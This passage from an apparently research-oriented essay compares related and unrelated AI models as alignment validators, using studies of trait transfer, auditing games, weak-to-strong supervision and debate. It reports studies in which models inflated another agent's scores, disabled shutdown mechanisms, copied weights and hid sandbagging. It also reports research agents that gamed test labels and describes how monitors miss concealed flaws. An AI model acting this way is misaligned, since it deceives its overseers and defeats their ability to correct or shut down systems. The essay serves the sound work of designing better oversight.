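*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A *steering vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity. Shifting the activity in that direction makes the model act as if it had received an instruction. The shift that produces a preference for owls also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in a way specific to that model. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also gives it the preference for owls.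 In an unrelated model, the corresponding direction does less to reproduce the numbers, so training is less likely to shift the model that way.

The experiments fit this account. A model's own steering vector reliably made its outputs easier to predict, while vectors from unrelated models worked less well. Traits that a vector couldn't induce, such as a love of giraffes, didn't pass to students either. Vectors did work between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one built for following instructions and one for reasoning. A related peer may therefore inherit the target's traits even if its final training was different.

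How strongly a student model picks up a teacher's trait depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when training could change only a very small add-on to its weights, but 3% of the time when training could change all the weights. More unique data also strengthened the effect. Students with all weights trainable still acquired the trait, but they needed orders of magnitude more examples. A frontier developer training on its own models' text might well have that many.

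Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on a tendency to cheat through number sequences. They steered a teacher to hack a computer chess game that it could win only by cheating, and had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on those sequences tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Sequences from an unsteered teacher had no such effect. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its numbers answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. A hidden trigger like this is especially hard to find in an audit.

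The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the numbers the teacher generated. A developer always has these probabilities for its own models, but a competitor that pays for answers usually doesn't. This is another reason to expect more inheritance within a company than between companies.

Using a different base model doesn't fully prevent traits from transferring between models. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between unrelated models. A variant called phantom transfer also works across base models, even though the teacher model answers ordinary questions and researchers filter out any mention of the trait. Later studies attributed this cross-model transfer to subtle hints that remained in the text.

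All these experiments measured the students' own behavior, not their judgment of other models. A validator that has inherited a flaw may still report it in the target, as Claude Opus 4 did with encouragement of delusional users. To test whether inheriting a flaw also affects judgment, a developer could train one copy of the validator on the outputs of a teacher with a known flaw and another copy on the outputs of a normal teacher. Both copies would then judge the same transcripts, some of which show the flaw. If the copy that has acquired the flaw overlooks it in more transcripts than the other copy does, inheritance affects judgment too.

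An easier first step is to run the same tests on the validator as on the target. If both models guess passwords at login screens, the developer should have an unrelated validator or a person check for that behaviour.

### Deliberate protection of another model

The most alarming possibility is that a validator recognizes a fault and lies about it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper from researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, reports that models sometimes do this for other models. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes the setting as a fictional company where a model had to assess another AI agent or manage its files. Doing the job faithfully would get the agent shut down, and nobody told the model to prevent that.

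In one task, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers against a benchmark, and the researchers had made sure the agent would fail. Some models raised the scores to keep the agent above the shutdown threshold. Gemini 3 Pro wrote elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers correct. Some models inflated the scores only when they thought nobody was watching. In other tasks, models switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's weights to another server. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, calling it unethical.

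Choosing a validator from a different lineage does not rule out protective behaviour. The researchers tested eight models from six developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai), and every one protected other agents in some way. They mainly compared how a model treated agents that had cooperated with it and agents that had not, and found that it protected the cooperative ones more. That leaves open whether a model protects its own relatives more than it protects a competitor's model.

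There are good reasons to doubt that a real validator would behave like this. The company was invented, and the researchers list role-play and imitation of patterns in training data among the possible explanations. Kahn also reports that Google DeepMind looked at earlier experiments in which models had schemed to save themselves. It found that most of the scheming came from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and that it almost disappeared without them. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

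*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different numbers when it ran that model again. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, human employees got about as much protection as AI agents.

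This is evidence against loyalty among AIs. It fits better with another explanation from the original researchers, "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). A validator with that aversion might be lenient with any target, related or not.

The replication also found that in the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 to 397 billion parameters, smaller models tended to protect other models more, though the trend wasn't smooth. If this holds for other families, a developer that chose a small, unrelated model to avoid collusion could get a more protective validator.

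The tendency varies between models. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put four models in similar situations and found that some overrode the shutdown, some refused on moral grounds, and some complied fully. A developer can therefore test candidate validators for it before choosing one.

A developer can test for favouritism by giving the validator the same flawed transcripts several times and changing only what it is told will follow a bad verdict: nothing, retraining of the target, or deletion of the target. If the scores rise with the stakes, the validator is protecting the target. The developer should also vary whether the validator seems to be observed, since some models inflated scores only when they seemed to be unobserved.

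In routine scoring, the simplest precaution is to leave the consequences of the scores out of the prompt. This doesn't work reliably when the validator has wide access to company information. Claude Mythos 5 could read much of Anthropic's internal chat when it reviewed the alignment findings on its successor, so it may well have known what the review was for.

### Running the comparison

A developer can combine the tests for leniency into one procedure.

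1. **Hide the target's identity.** Remove the names of the model and its developer from the transcripts, and present each one in a fresh conversation as somebody else's work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which tested ten frontier models, found that models often rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as their own. Then repeat the scoring with the real name and with a false one. Anthropic did something similar when it measured how much more leniently Mythos 5.1 scored transcripts that it was told came from Claude.
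2. **Have an unrelated model judge the same transcripts.** Use the same instructions, and choose a model that neither learned from the target's family nor wrote training data for it, as far as anyone can establish.
3. **Compare the gaps.** Include transcripts from a third developer's models, so that a difference in overall strictness doesn't look like bias.

Suppose the related validator flags 12% of the target's transcripts and the unrelated one flags 18%. On the third developer's transcripts, they flag 20% and 22%. The related validator is 2 points more lenient in general and 6 points more lenient toward the target, so the extra leniency is 4 points.

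Removing model names from answers leaves their style intact. In Li and colleagues' study, the judges did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' writing but favored it anyway, while a small program trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the bias of one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test with human labels, however, paraphrasing didn't help. Paraphrasing could also erase evidence that a validator needs. Measuring the judge's bias on a separate set of cases and adjusting its scores accordingly worked best in that test, reducing the excess of errors in the related model's favor from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

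The comparison needs many transcripts. With 1,258 runs, *BAITBENCH* could estimate each effect only to within about 3 points either way, and halving that margin would take roughly four times as many runs. If the target rarely misbehaves, both validators will flag almost nothing, and the gaps between them will be uninformative. The developer can avoid this problem by planting the same flaws in a model from the target's family and in an unrelated one, then comparing how many each validator misses. Planting the flaws also supplies ground-truth labels.

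Without labels, a gap between the two validators doesn't show which one is right. The related validator may be lenient toward the target, or the unrelated one may be harsh toward a competitor. People should therefore read a sample of the cases on which the two disagree, though even this may not show which is right. When annotators labeled a small set of mostly difficult *BAITBENCH* runs, each judge matched them on 19 of 25 usable cases.

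A capability gap can also distort the result. If the target's transcripts are harder to follow than the third developer's, a weaker unrelated validator will miss more flaws in them. Its flag rate on the target will drop toward the related validator's, hiding the related validator's leniency. The comparison transcripts should therefore come from models about as strong as the target.

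## How to choose between a weaker outsider and a related peer

The choice depends on what other checks the target model will get. If the validator is the only check, the developer needs the candidate that misses the fewest flaws. If there is already another check, the developer needs the candidate that catches the most flaws missed by that check, which may be one that catches fewer flaws overall.

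Suppose a related peer misses 20% of the target's flaws and an outsider misses 40%. If the target will get no other check, the peer is the better choice.

### Adding a second check

Now suppose the developer already has a check of its own, such as an audit by the previous model, and this check also misses 20% of flaws. A flaw stays undetected only if both checks miss it:

share missed by both = m₁·m₂ + φ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

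Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the error correlation, calculated on misses alone. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the additional overlap. If φ is 0.6 for the peer and 0.1 for the outsider, again for illustration, the results are:

- Related peer: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04 + 0.096 = 13.6%
- Outsider: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.08 + 0.02 = 10.0%

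The outsider is now the better choice, although it misses twice as many flaws overall as the peer. It catches half of the flaws that the first check misses, while the peer catches about a third. The outsider keeps this advantage until its own miss rate reaches about 58%.

A validator that catches nothing, however independent, leaves undetected the 20% of flaws that the first check misses. A capable validator that misses exactly the same flaws has the same result. A validator therefore helps only if it has some minimum competence and its misses don't completely overlap with the first check's. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) draws a similar distinction for programs that vote. Weak programs may be unreliable together even if they fail independently, and strong ones may gain little from voting if they fail together.

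The same φ can mean different things for validators with different miss rates. If an outsider misses 40% of flaws, a φ of 0.61 already means it misses every flaw the first check misses. In this example, the outsider loses its advantage over the peer once its φ exceeds about 0.29.

A φ of 0.1 may well be too optimistic, since Kohli's judges averaged 0.39 and a shared model family added only about 0.05. If φ is 0.39 for the outsider and 0.44 for the peer, the outsider leaves 15.6% of flaws undetected and the peer 11.0%. To match the peer, the outsider would have to miss no more than about 23% of flaws. The figures for alignment verdicts may differ, but a much weaker outsider is the better second check only if its errors overlap far less than the peer's, and a developer shouldn't assume this smaller overlap.

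A rival peer largely avoids the trade-off. With a 20% miss rate and a φ of 0.1, it would leave 5.6% of flaws undetected, and even with a φ of 0.39 it would leave 10.2%. A developer should try to get one before settling for a weaker outsider or a related peer.

### What the extra alarms cost

A validator that flags everything never misses a flaw, so miss rates alone would make it look perfect. In *CrossAudit*, Dong and Chen (2026) had two AI auditors check 30 synthetic research records containing 43 planted defects. By the most lenient scoring, a Claude auditor found 38 and GPT-5.1 found 41. But GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 records, including the ten clean ones, while Claude blocked none of the clean ones. Many of the false alarms may have come from an ambiguous rule that GPT-5.1 read literally. The two auditors also ran in different software with different settings, so the result is weak evidence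 about the two companies' models in general.

If the developer investigates every alarm from either check, the total false-alarm rate is the sum of the two rates minus the share of clean cases that both flag. The formula above gives that share when false-alarm rates replace miss rates. Suppose the developer's own check has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding an independent outsider with a rate of 15% brings the total to 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.0075, or about 19%. Adding a related peer with a rate of 5% and a φ of 0.6 instead brings it to 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.031, or about 7%. Overlap makes the peer less useful for finding flaws, but it also reduces the number of false alarms the developer has to investigate.

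Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a flaw. The developer's own check finds 80 of them. The outsider finds another 10 and adds about 1,410 false alarms, while the peer finds another 6 and adds about 190. The outsider therefore adds roughly 140 false alarms for each extra flaw it finds, and the peer adds roughly 30.

Whether the outsider is worth using depends on how long each alarm takes to investigate. If someone can settle an alarm in ten minutes by looking at a log, 1,410 alarms take about 235 hours. At 90 minutes each, they take more than 2,100 hours, about a year of one person's work.

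Reviewers may not be able to settle an alarm about subtle sabotage even in 90 minutes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave people that long, with AI help, to decide whether a researcher had sabotaged a project. At a threshold of 50% confidence, the auditors flagged sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and in 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. At these rates, if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct.

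A developer can usually reduce a validator's false alarms by raising the score that triggers an alarm, though this also increases misses. It should therefore compare candidates at thresholds that produce a manageable number of alarms. An outsider held to a 5% false-alarm rate might miss more than 58% of flaws and lose its advantage.

### Estimating the rates with planted flaws

To estimate these rates, the developer can train several copies of the target or a close relative, some with a planted flaw and some without. Every candidate then judges the same transcripts from these copies without being told which copies have the flaw. Because the test models belong to the target's family, a related peer's miss rate will include any leniency toward its relatives.

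To choose a second check without estimating φ, the developer can collect the planted flaws that its existing check missed and count how many each candidate also misses. In the first example, the peer misses 68% of them and the outsider 50%. Multiplying by the first check's 20% miss rate gives the same 13.6% and 10.0% as before. But the first check would miss only about 40 of 200 planted flaws, and a share of 50% measured on 40 flaws has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The developer may need several hundred planted flaws to tell the two candidates apart reliably.

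The test needs both flawed and clean cases. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reviewed the same 40 runs of AI agents and agreed on all 120 verdicts. This suggests that they weren't biased toward related models, but they flagged nothing, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would miss the same flaws. A small number of clean cases isn't very informative either. Dong and Chen point out that Claude wrongly blocked none of ten clean records, which shows only that its false-alarm rate is probably below 26%.

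Candidates also need identical working conditions, because a difference in setup could easily be mistaken for a difference between validators. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, an auditing tool that pairs an investigator model with a judge. When they gave the investigator examples of the target's past behavior, the average score for reward hacking in one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. A short description of a related benchmark, without any examples, produced most of that increase.

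Slater and colleagues also had trouble with refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge so many transcripts that they replaced it with three open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked it from running some audits of harmful compliance. If a validator refuses a flawed transcript and nobody else reads it, the developer should count that as a miss.

When a developer tests candidate validators, the instructions should not reveal the flaw unless the real check will include the same hint. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested judges on ten kinds of hidden manipulation. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases when told which kind to look for and 20% when not told. o3, a model built for longer reasoning, missed 22% and 52%. A developer can't rely on a model's general reputation to predict its miss rate.

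### What auditing games have found

Auditing games test a whole investigation, including the choice of what to ask the target. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different access searched for a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

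Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single run found the objective 13% of the time. Single runs tended to fixate on early guesses, and combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Repeating an investigation can therefore help much more than repeating a verdict, because separate runs can follow different leads. The agent relied heavily on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data, and outsiders rarely get that kind of access.

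Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The targets were versions of Llama, and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an outsider well below the frontier. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses identified the behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Because the investigator was always the same, these results can't show how much its strength or lineage mattered.

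The best evidence on those points comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who also tested nine AI auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws. Auditors with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index generally found more of them, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers also calculated how many of the 17 major flaws two auditors found between them, giving half credit for a partial diagnosis:

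| First auditor | Alone | With a second report from the same model | With GPT-5.6 Sol | With a human auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.1% | 55.9% | 56.6% | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.2% | 47.1% | 56.6% | 44.6% |

The people were the closest to a weaker outsider, since they found 25.2% of the major flaws on their own. The formula above gives an error correlation with Fable 5.1 of roughly 0.3 for the people and 0.5 for a second Fable report. Although the people overlapped less with Fable, they added less than the second report because they found fewer flaws.

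Whether two models came from the same developer was a poor guide to how much their reports overlapped. Adding a Sol report to a Fable report contributed about as much as adding a second Fable report. Adding a Sol report to an Astra report contributed twice as much as adding a second Astra report, even though Sol and Astra come from the same company.

These results depend on 17 flaws planted by one person, and they assume that someone can pick the correct diagnoses out of two reports. The people had also seen audits written by a Claude model, so they weren't fully independent of Fable. Because a human planted the flaws, the experiment couldn't show whether an auditor would be lenient toward a related model.

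### Why concealed flaws are harder

A validator that does well on planted flaws may do much worse on a model that hides its flaws. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, along with two benign ones. A person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when summarizing thousands of them. The person found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

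The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, in which some models hid their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first phase, the auditors misjudged most of the models and flagged every benign one. The two games differed in several ways, so concealment may not explain the whole gap in results.

*AuditBench* allows a closer comparison. Before concealment training, its models admitted their hidden behavior on 9% or 51% of test prompts, depending on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted it. The stronger of two kinds of concealment training cut these rates to 1% or 2%. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups differed in both planting method and concealment training.

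*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor that could only converse with it found the bias (a correlation of 0.79). A developer that tests validators on models that often state their biases will underestimate how much the validators miss.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that developed more diffusely, because narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal activity. A target may also behave well because it recognizes the audit. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work in which the audit transcript was rated less realistic than a matching one from real use in 95% of comparisons.

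The peer and the outsider both miss flaws that leave no trace in the transcript, so the choice between them matters less for these flaws. If a third of all flaws leave no trace and the illustrative rates apply to the rest, about 40% of flaws go undetected when the developer adds the outsider to its own check, compared with 42% when it adds the peer. The developer would gain more from better evidence than from changing validators.

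### The case for each

The best argument for the related peer is that capability has the clearest measured effect on detection, while the benefit of a separate lineage is mostly assumed. Stronger auditors found more sabotage. Errors were correlated nearly as strongly between model families as within them, and judges with concrete evidence showed little leniency toward related models. The developer can also give the peer confidential material that it would not share with a competitor, and the peer may raise fewer false alarms.

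The best argument for the outsider is that a validator's average record is a poor guide to how well it will catch the flaws that remain at the final check. If related models graded the target's training and audited its early versions, developers will already have fixed most of the flaws those models could recognize. The remaining flaws are mainly ones that related models miss, so a related peer will do worse on them than its average record suggests. An outsider with a mediocre overall record may catch more of them.

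The two arguments conflict only if the outsider catches more of the remaining flaws. A developer can find out by testing both candidates on flaws that its existing checks have missed.

### Rules for choosing

**For a sole check**, the best choice is the candidate that misses the fewest planted flaws at an acceptable false-alarm rate, whether or not it is related to the target. In the first example, this is the peer. The main exception is a target with many flaws that the peer has inherited and can't recognize. If the peer misses all of those and 20% of the rest, it does no better than the outsider once inherited flaws make up a quarter of the target's total. A developer should also confirm that the check is the only one, because if related models already screened the target during training, the validator is in effect a second check.

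The best second checker is the candidate that catches the most flaws missed by the first, after allowing for its false alarms. If there is no time to measure this, a rival peer is the default choice. If none is available, the stronger model is the better choice unless the outsider is nearly as good at the task.

**If the developer suspects an inherited flaw**, it should have an outsider look for that specific flaw and should not rely on a related peer to rule it out. A fairly weak outsider may be good enough, because a specific instruction can make up for a lot of missing capability, as it did for o3 in *Unknown Unknowns*.

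**If the developer suspects a concealed flaw**, it should first widen access to the target's training data and internal activity, then run several separate investigations with the strongest validator it can trust and have people read the most suspicious transcripts. That validator will often be a related peer, because an outsider is unlikely to get the same access. An outside evaluator can help by secretly planting flaws in some test models to see whether the investigations find them.

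Even with such access, failing to find a concealed flaw is only weak evidence that a model has none. On the *AuditBench* models with the stronger concealment training, tools that read internal activity lowered the investigator's success rate by about 4 points on average. A developer who worries that a model is hiding an ability may be able to remove the problem without first proving that it exists. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of every underperforming model by training it on a single correct example of the task.

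### When validators disagree

The developer can handle disagreements more easily if it knows how often each kind of alarm points to a real flaw. The table applies the earlier illustrative rates for the developer's own check and the outsider to 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which are flawed.

| Who raises an alarm | Flawed transcripts | Clean transcripts | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 74 | 40% |
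| Only the developer's check | 30 | 421 | 7% |
| Only the outsider | 10 | 1,411 | 0.7% |
| Neither | 10 | 7,994 | 0.1% |

The developer should first investigate the alarms that both validators raise, then those that only its own check raises. When only the outsider raises an alarm, the transcript is slightly less likely to be flawed than one picked at random, because the developer's stronger check has already passed it. But all the extra flaws the outsider finds are among these alarms, so it would add nothing if the developer ignored them. If there are too many to read, the developer can start with those that allege the most serious flaws or point to concrete evidence, then read a random sample of the rest.

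Dong and Chen propose a procedure for settling disputes over research written by an AI agent and audited by another company's model. Ordinary scripts first check everything a script can, and no model may overrule a failure they find. The auditor can block the work only by citing a written rule. A person may dispute a finding once, with reasons, and the auditor then withdraws or upholds it. If the problem remains after a fixed number of revisions (three by default), a person decides.

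Dong used a variant of this in a chemistry project, with an OpenAI-based auditor checking a Claude-based agent. Over 21 audits, the auditor raised 23 distinct findings, and later audits confirmed fixes for 20 of them. The project had no comparison without the auditor, so nobody knows how many of these problems would have been found anyway.

Much of the procedure carries over to alignment checks. If two validators disagree about what the target did, checking the logs may settle it. If they disagree only about whether it was a fault, the instructions are probably ambiguous, and a person should decide the case and clarify the rule before the next audit. When the possible flaw is serious, the developer should hold the release until someone has determined whether it is a flaw.

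Repeated revision is riskier for a model than for a research record. If a developer retrains the target until the outsider stops flagging problems, the target may learn to avoid detection while keeping the flaw. A validator whose verdicts were not used in the retraining should do the final check.

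## How to get better verdicts from a weaker validator

A developer that can get only a weaker outside validator can still try to improve that validator's verdicts. In weak-to-strong oversight, a weaker model can either label examples for training a stronger model or judge the stronger model's work. The best-known results are about training, and a weak model that provides useful training labels may still be a poor judge.

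Suppose a weak supervisor answers 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and a strong model trained on its labels answers 850 correctly. Say the strong model corrects 100 of the supervisor's 200 errors, repeats the other 100 and makes 50 new ones. If the supervisor then uses its own answers to grade the strong model, it will flag the 50 new errors and the 100 corrections, and pass the 100 shared errors. It therefore misses two thirds of the strong model's errors, and two thirds of the answers it flags are correct.

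In training experiments, researchers can use an answer key to tell whether training has worked, but a developer checking a new model's alignment mostly lacks one. The models in these experiments also usually have no reason to mislead their supervisor, while a misaligned target might have one.

Training could still lead to better verdicts indirectly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues hoped in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that weak supervisors might one day train very capable safety classifiers. A developer could have an outsider label transcripts, train a strong model on the labels and use that model as the validator. But the strong model would usually be the developer's own, so the validator would be a related peer trained on an outsider's labels.

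### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, used small models to supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people supervising models smarter than themselves. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels for a task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model (the student) on those labels, mistakes included.
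3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could have done.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

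The models came from the GPT-4 family and covered a ten-million-fold range in pretraining compute. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the gap is small | Falls |
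| Predicting which of two replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly flat |

Predicting people's preferences is the closest of these to judging alignment, and it had the worst results.

Burns and colleagues think student models can surpass their supervisors because a large model has already learned much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate the task. Students copied some of their supervisors' errors, but larger students copied fewer. Training through two models of intermediate size, much like a chain of successive checks, helped on chess, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences.

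The biggest improvement came from also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is risky for alignment, though, because it reduces the supervisor's influence where the two models disagree. A developer who doubts the strong model's values most needs the outsider's opinion in those cases.

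Burns and colleagues reported that none of their methods worked in every setting. They also noted that the large models had seen people doing similar tasks in their pretraining text, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to draw out, and that future models may find human errors easier to imitate than the large models found the small models' errors. All the models shared the same general architecture and pretraining data, so the experiment didn't test a supervisor from a separate lineage.

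The theoretical paper *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits come from the weak supervising model and the training objective. It concludes that the weak model needs to be accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and that training too much on its labels makes the strong model copy its mistakes.

Some newer methods recover far more of the gap, at least in small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better training methods, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

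The agents' best method also worked on new math and coding datasets. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of what the larger model knew. The agents also cheated, for example by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out some of the correct test labels.

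### What makes a good supervisor

Goel and colleagues tested whether a student model learns more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. They paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they used CAPA to measure how similar each pair's mistakes were. Students gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85).

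Much of this correlation reflects the gap in accuracy, since a supervisor that is far more accurate than its student both differs from it more and has more to teach it. When Goel and colleagues held that gap constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. They note that they didn't establish causation.

On average, students started at 75.1% accuracy. The supervisors were smaller but scored 4.1 points higher because they had already trained on the task. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, to 82.5%. Training on correct labels raised it by 11.2 points, which puts the PGR at about 0.46.

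Goel and colleagues attribute part of the gain to *complementary knowledge*, which is what the supervisor knows and the student doesn't. To look for it, they picked out questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right. Some of that may be luck, because two training runs rarely give identical answers, but the student's own knowledge probably doesn't explain all of it. A student that could combine everything its supervisor and the copy knew would gain 14.1 points.

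Strength matters too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) found that a smaller capability gap between supervisor and student led to larger gains in the quality of chat replies. A supervisor with 7 billion parameters improved a student of the same size much more than one with 1.5 billion did. The supervisor and student always came from the same model family, so this result doesn't show what a supervisor from a different family would add. Burns and colleagues also found that stronger supervisors recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks and chess.

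Together, these results favor a supervisor that is close to the student in strength but makes different mistakes. A rival peer is the most likely to have both qualities, but it is also the hardest validator to get. It may still make many of the student's mistakes, because stronger models tend to share more errors.

### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

If a supervisor makes the same error as the strong model, its labels reinforce that error. If the supervisor is unsure, the strong model gets little correction and may become confident in a wrong answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Yang, Shen and colleagues describing strong models that satisfied a weak supervisor on prompts it understood but stayed misaligned on others.

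*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of a strong model's errors fall in such blind spots, by counting those it made confidently while the weak model was close to undecided. The paper calls this deception, but the measure uses only the two models' confidence scores and doesn't require intent to deceive.

In tests of four combinations of training methods on two sets of human preferences about replies, the best warning sign among the statistics compared was high variance in the strong model's scores. How closely the two models' scores moved together was a weaker sign and hard to interpret, because models can agree when they make the same error.

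A developer can apply the same idea to verdicts by having people review the cases where the target model seems confident and the outside validator is undecided. This won't catch errors in cases where both models are confident.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to oversee stronger models. In an alignment check, it could work like this:

1. The developer asks a question with two possible answers, such as whether the target sabotaged the code in a transcript.
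2. Two capable models, often copies of the same one, each defend one answer.
3. Over several rounds, they cite evidence and attack each other's arguments.
4. The weaker judge reads the exchange and picks the answer it finds more convincing.
5. If the developer is also training the debaters, the winner gets a reward.

Researchers hope that a judge in a debate can recognize a flaw once a debater points it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone. This works only if a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge can question the model.

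*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts early experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. They also found that a more capable consultant made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with it more often. The same year, Kenton and others tested weak AI judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges could see the whole problem. The gains from debate were smaller, and it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

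*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking. A validator usually has the transcript already, so the less encouraging 2024 results are probably the better guide for alignment checks.

In their own experiments, a strong model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how the judge's score changed compared with consultancy. Scores range from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The last column is based on reviews of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

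| Strong model and judge | Change in the judge's score | How often the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
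| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic said. Where debate worked, it cut the miss rate by 7 to 10 points and left the false-alarm rate about the same.

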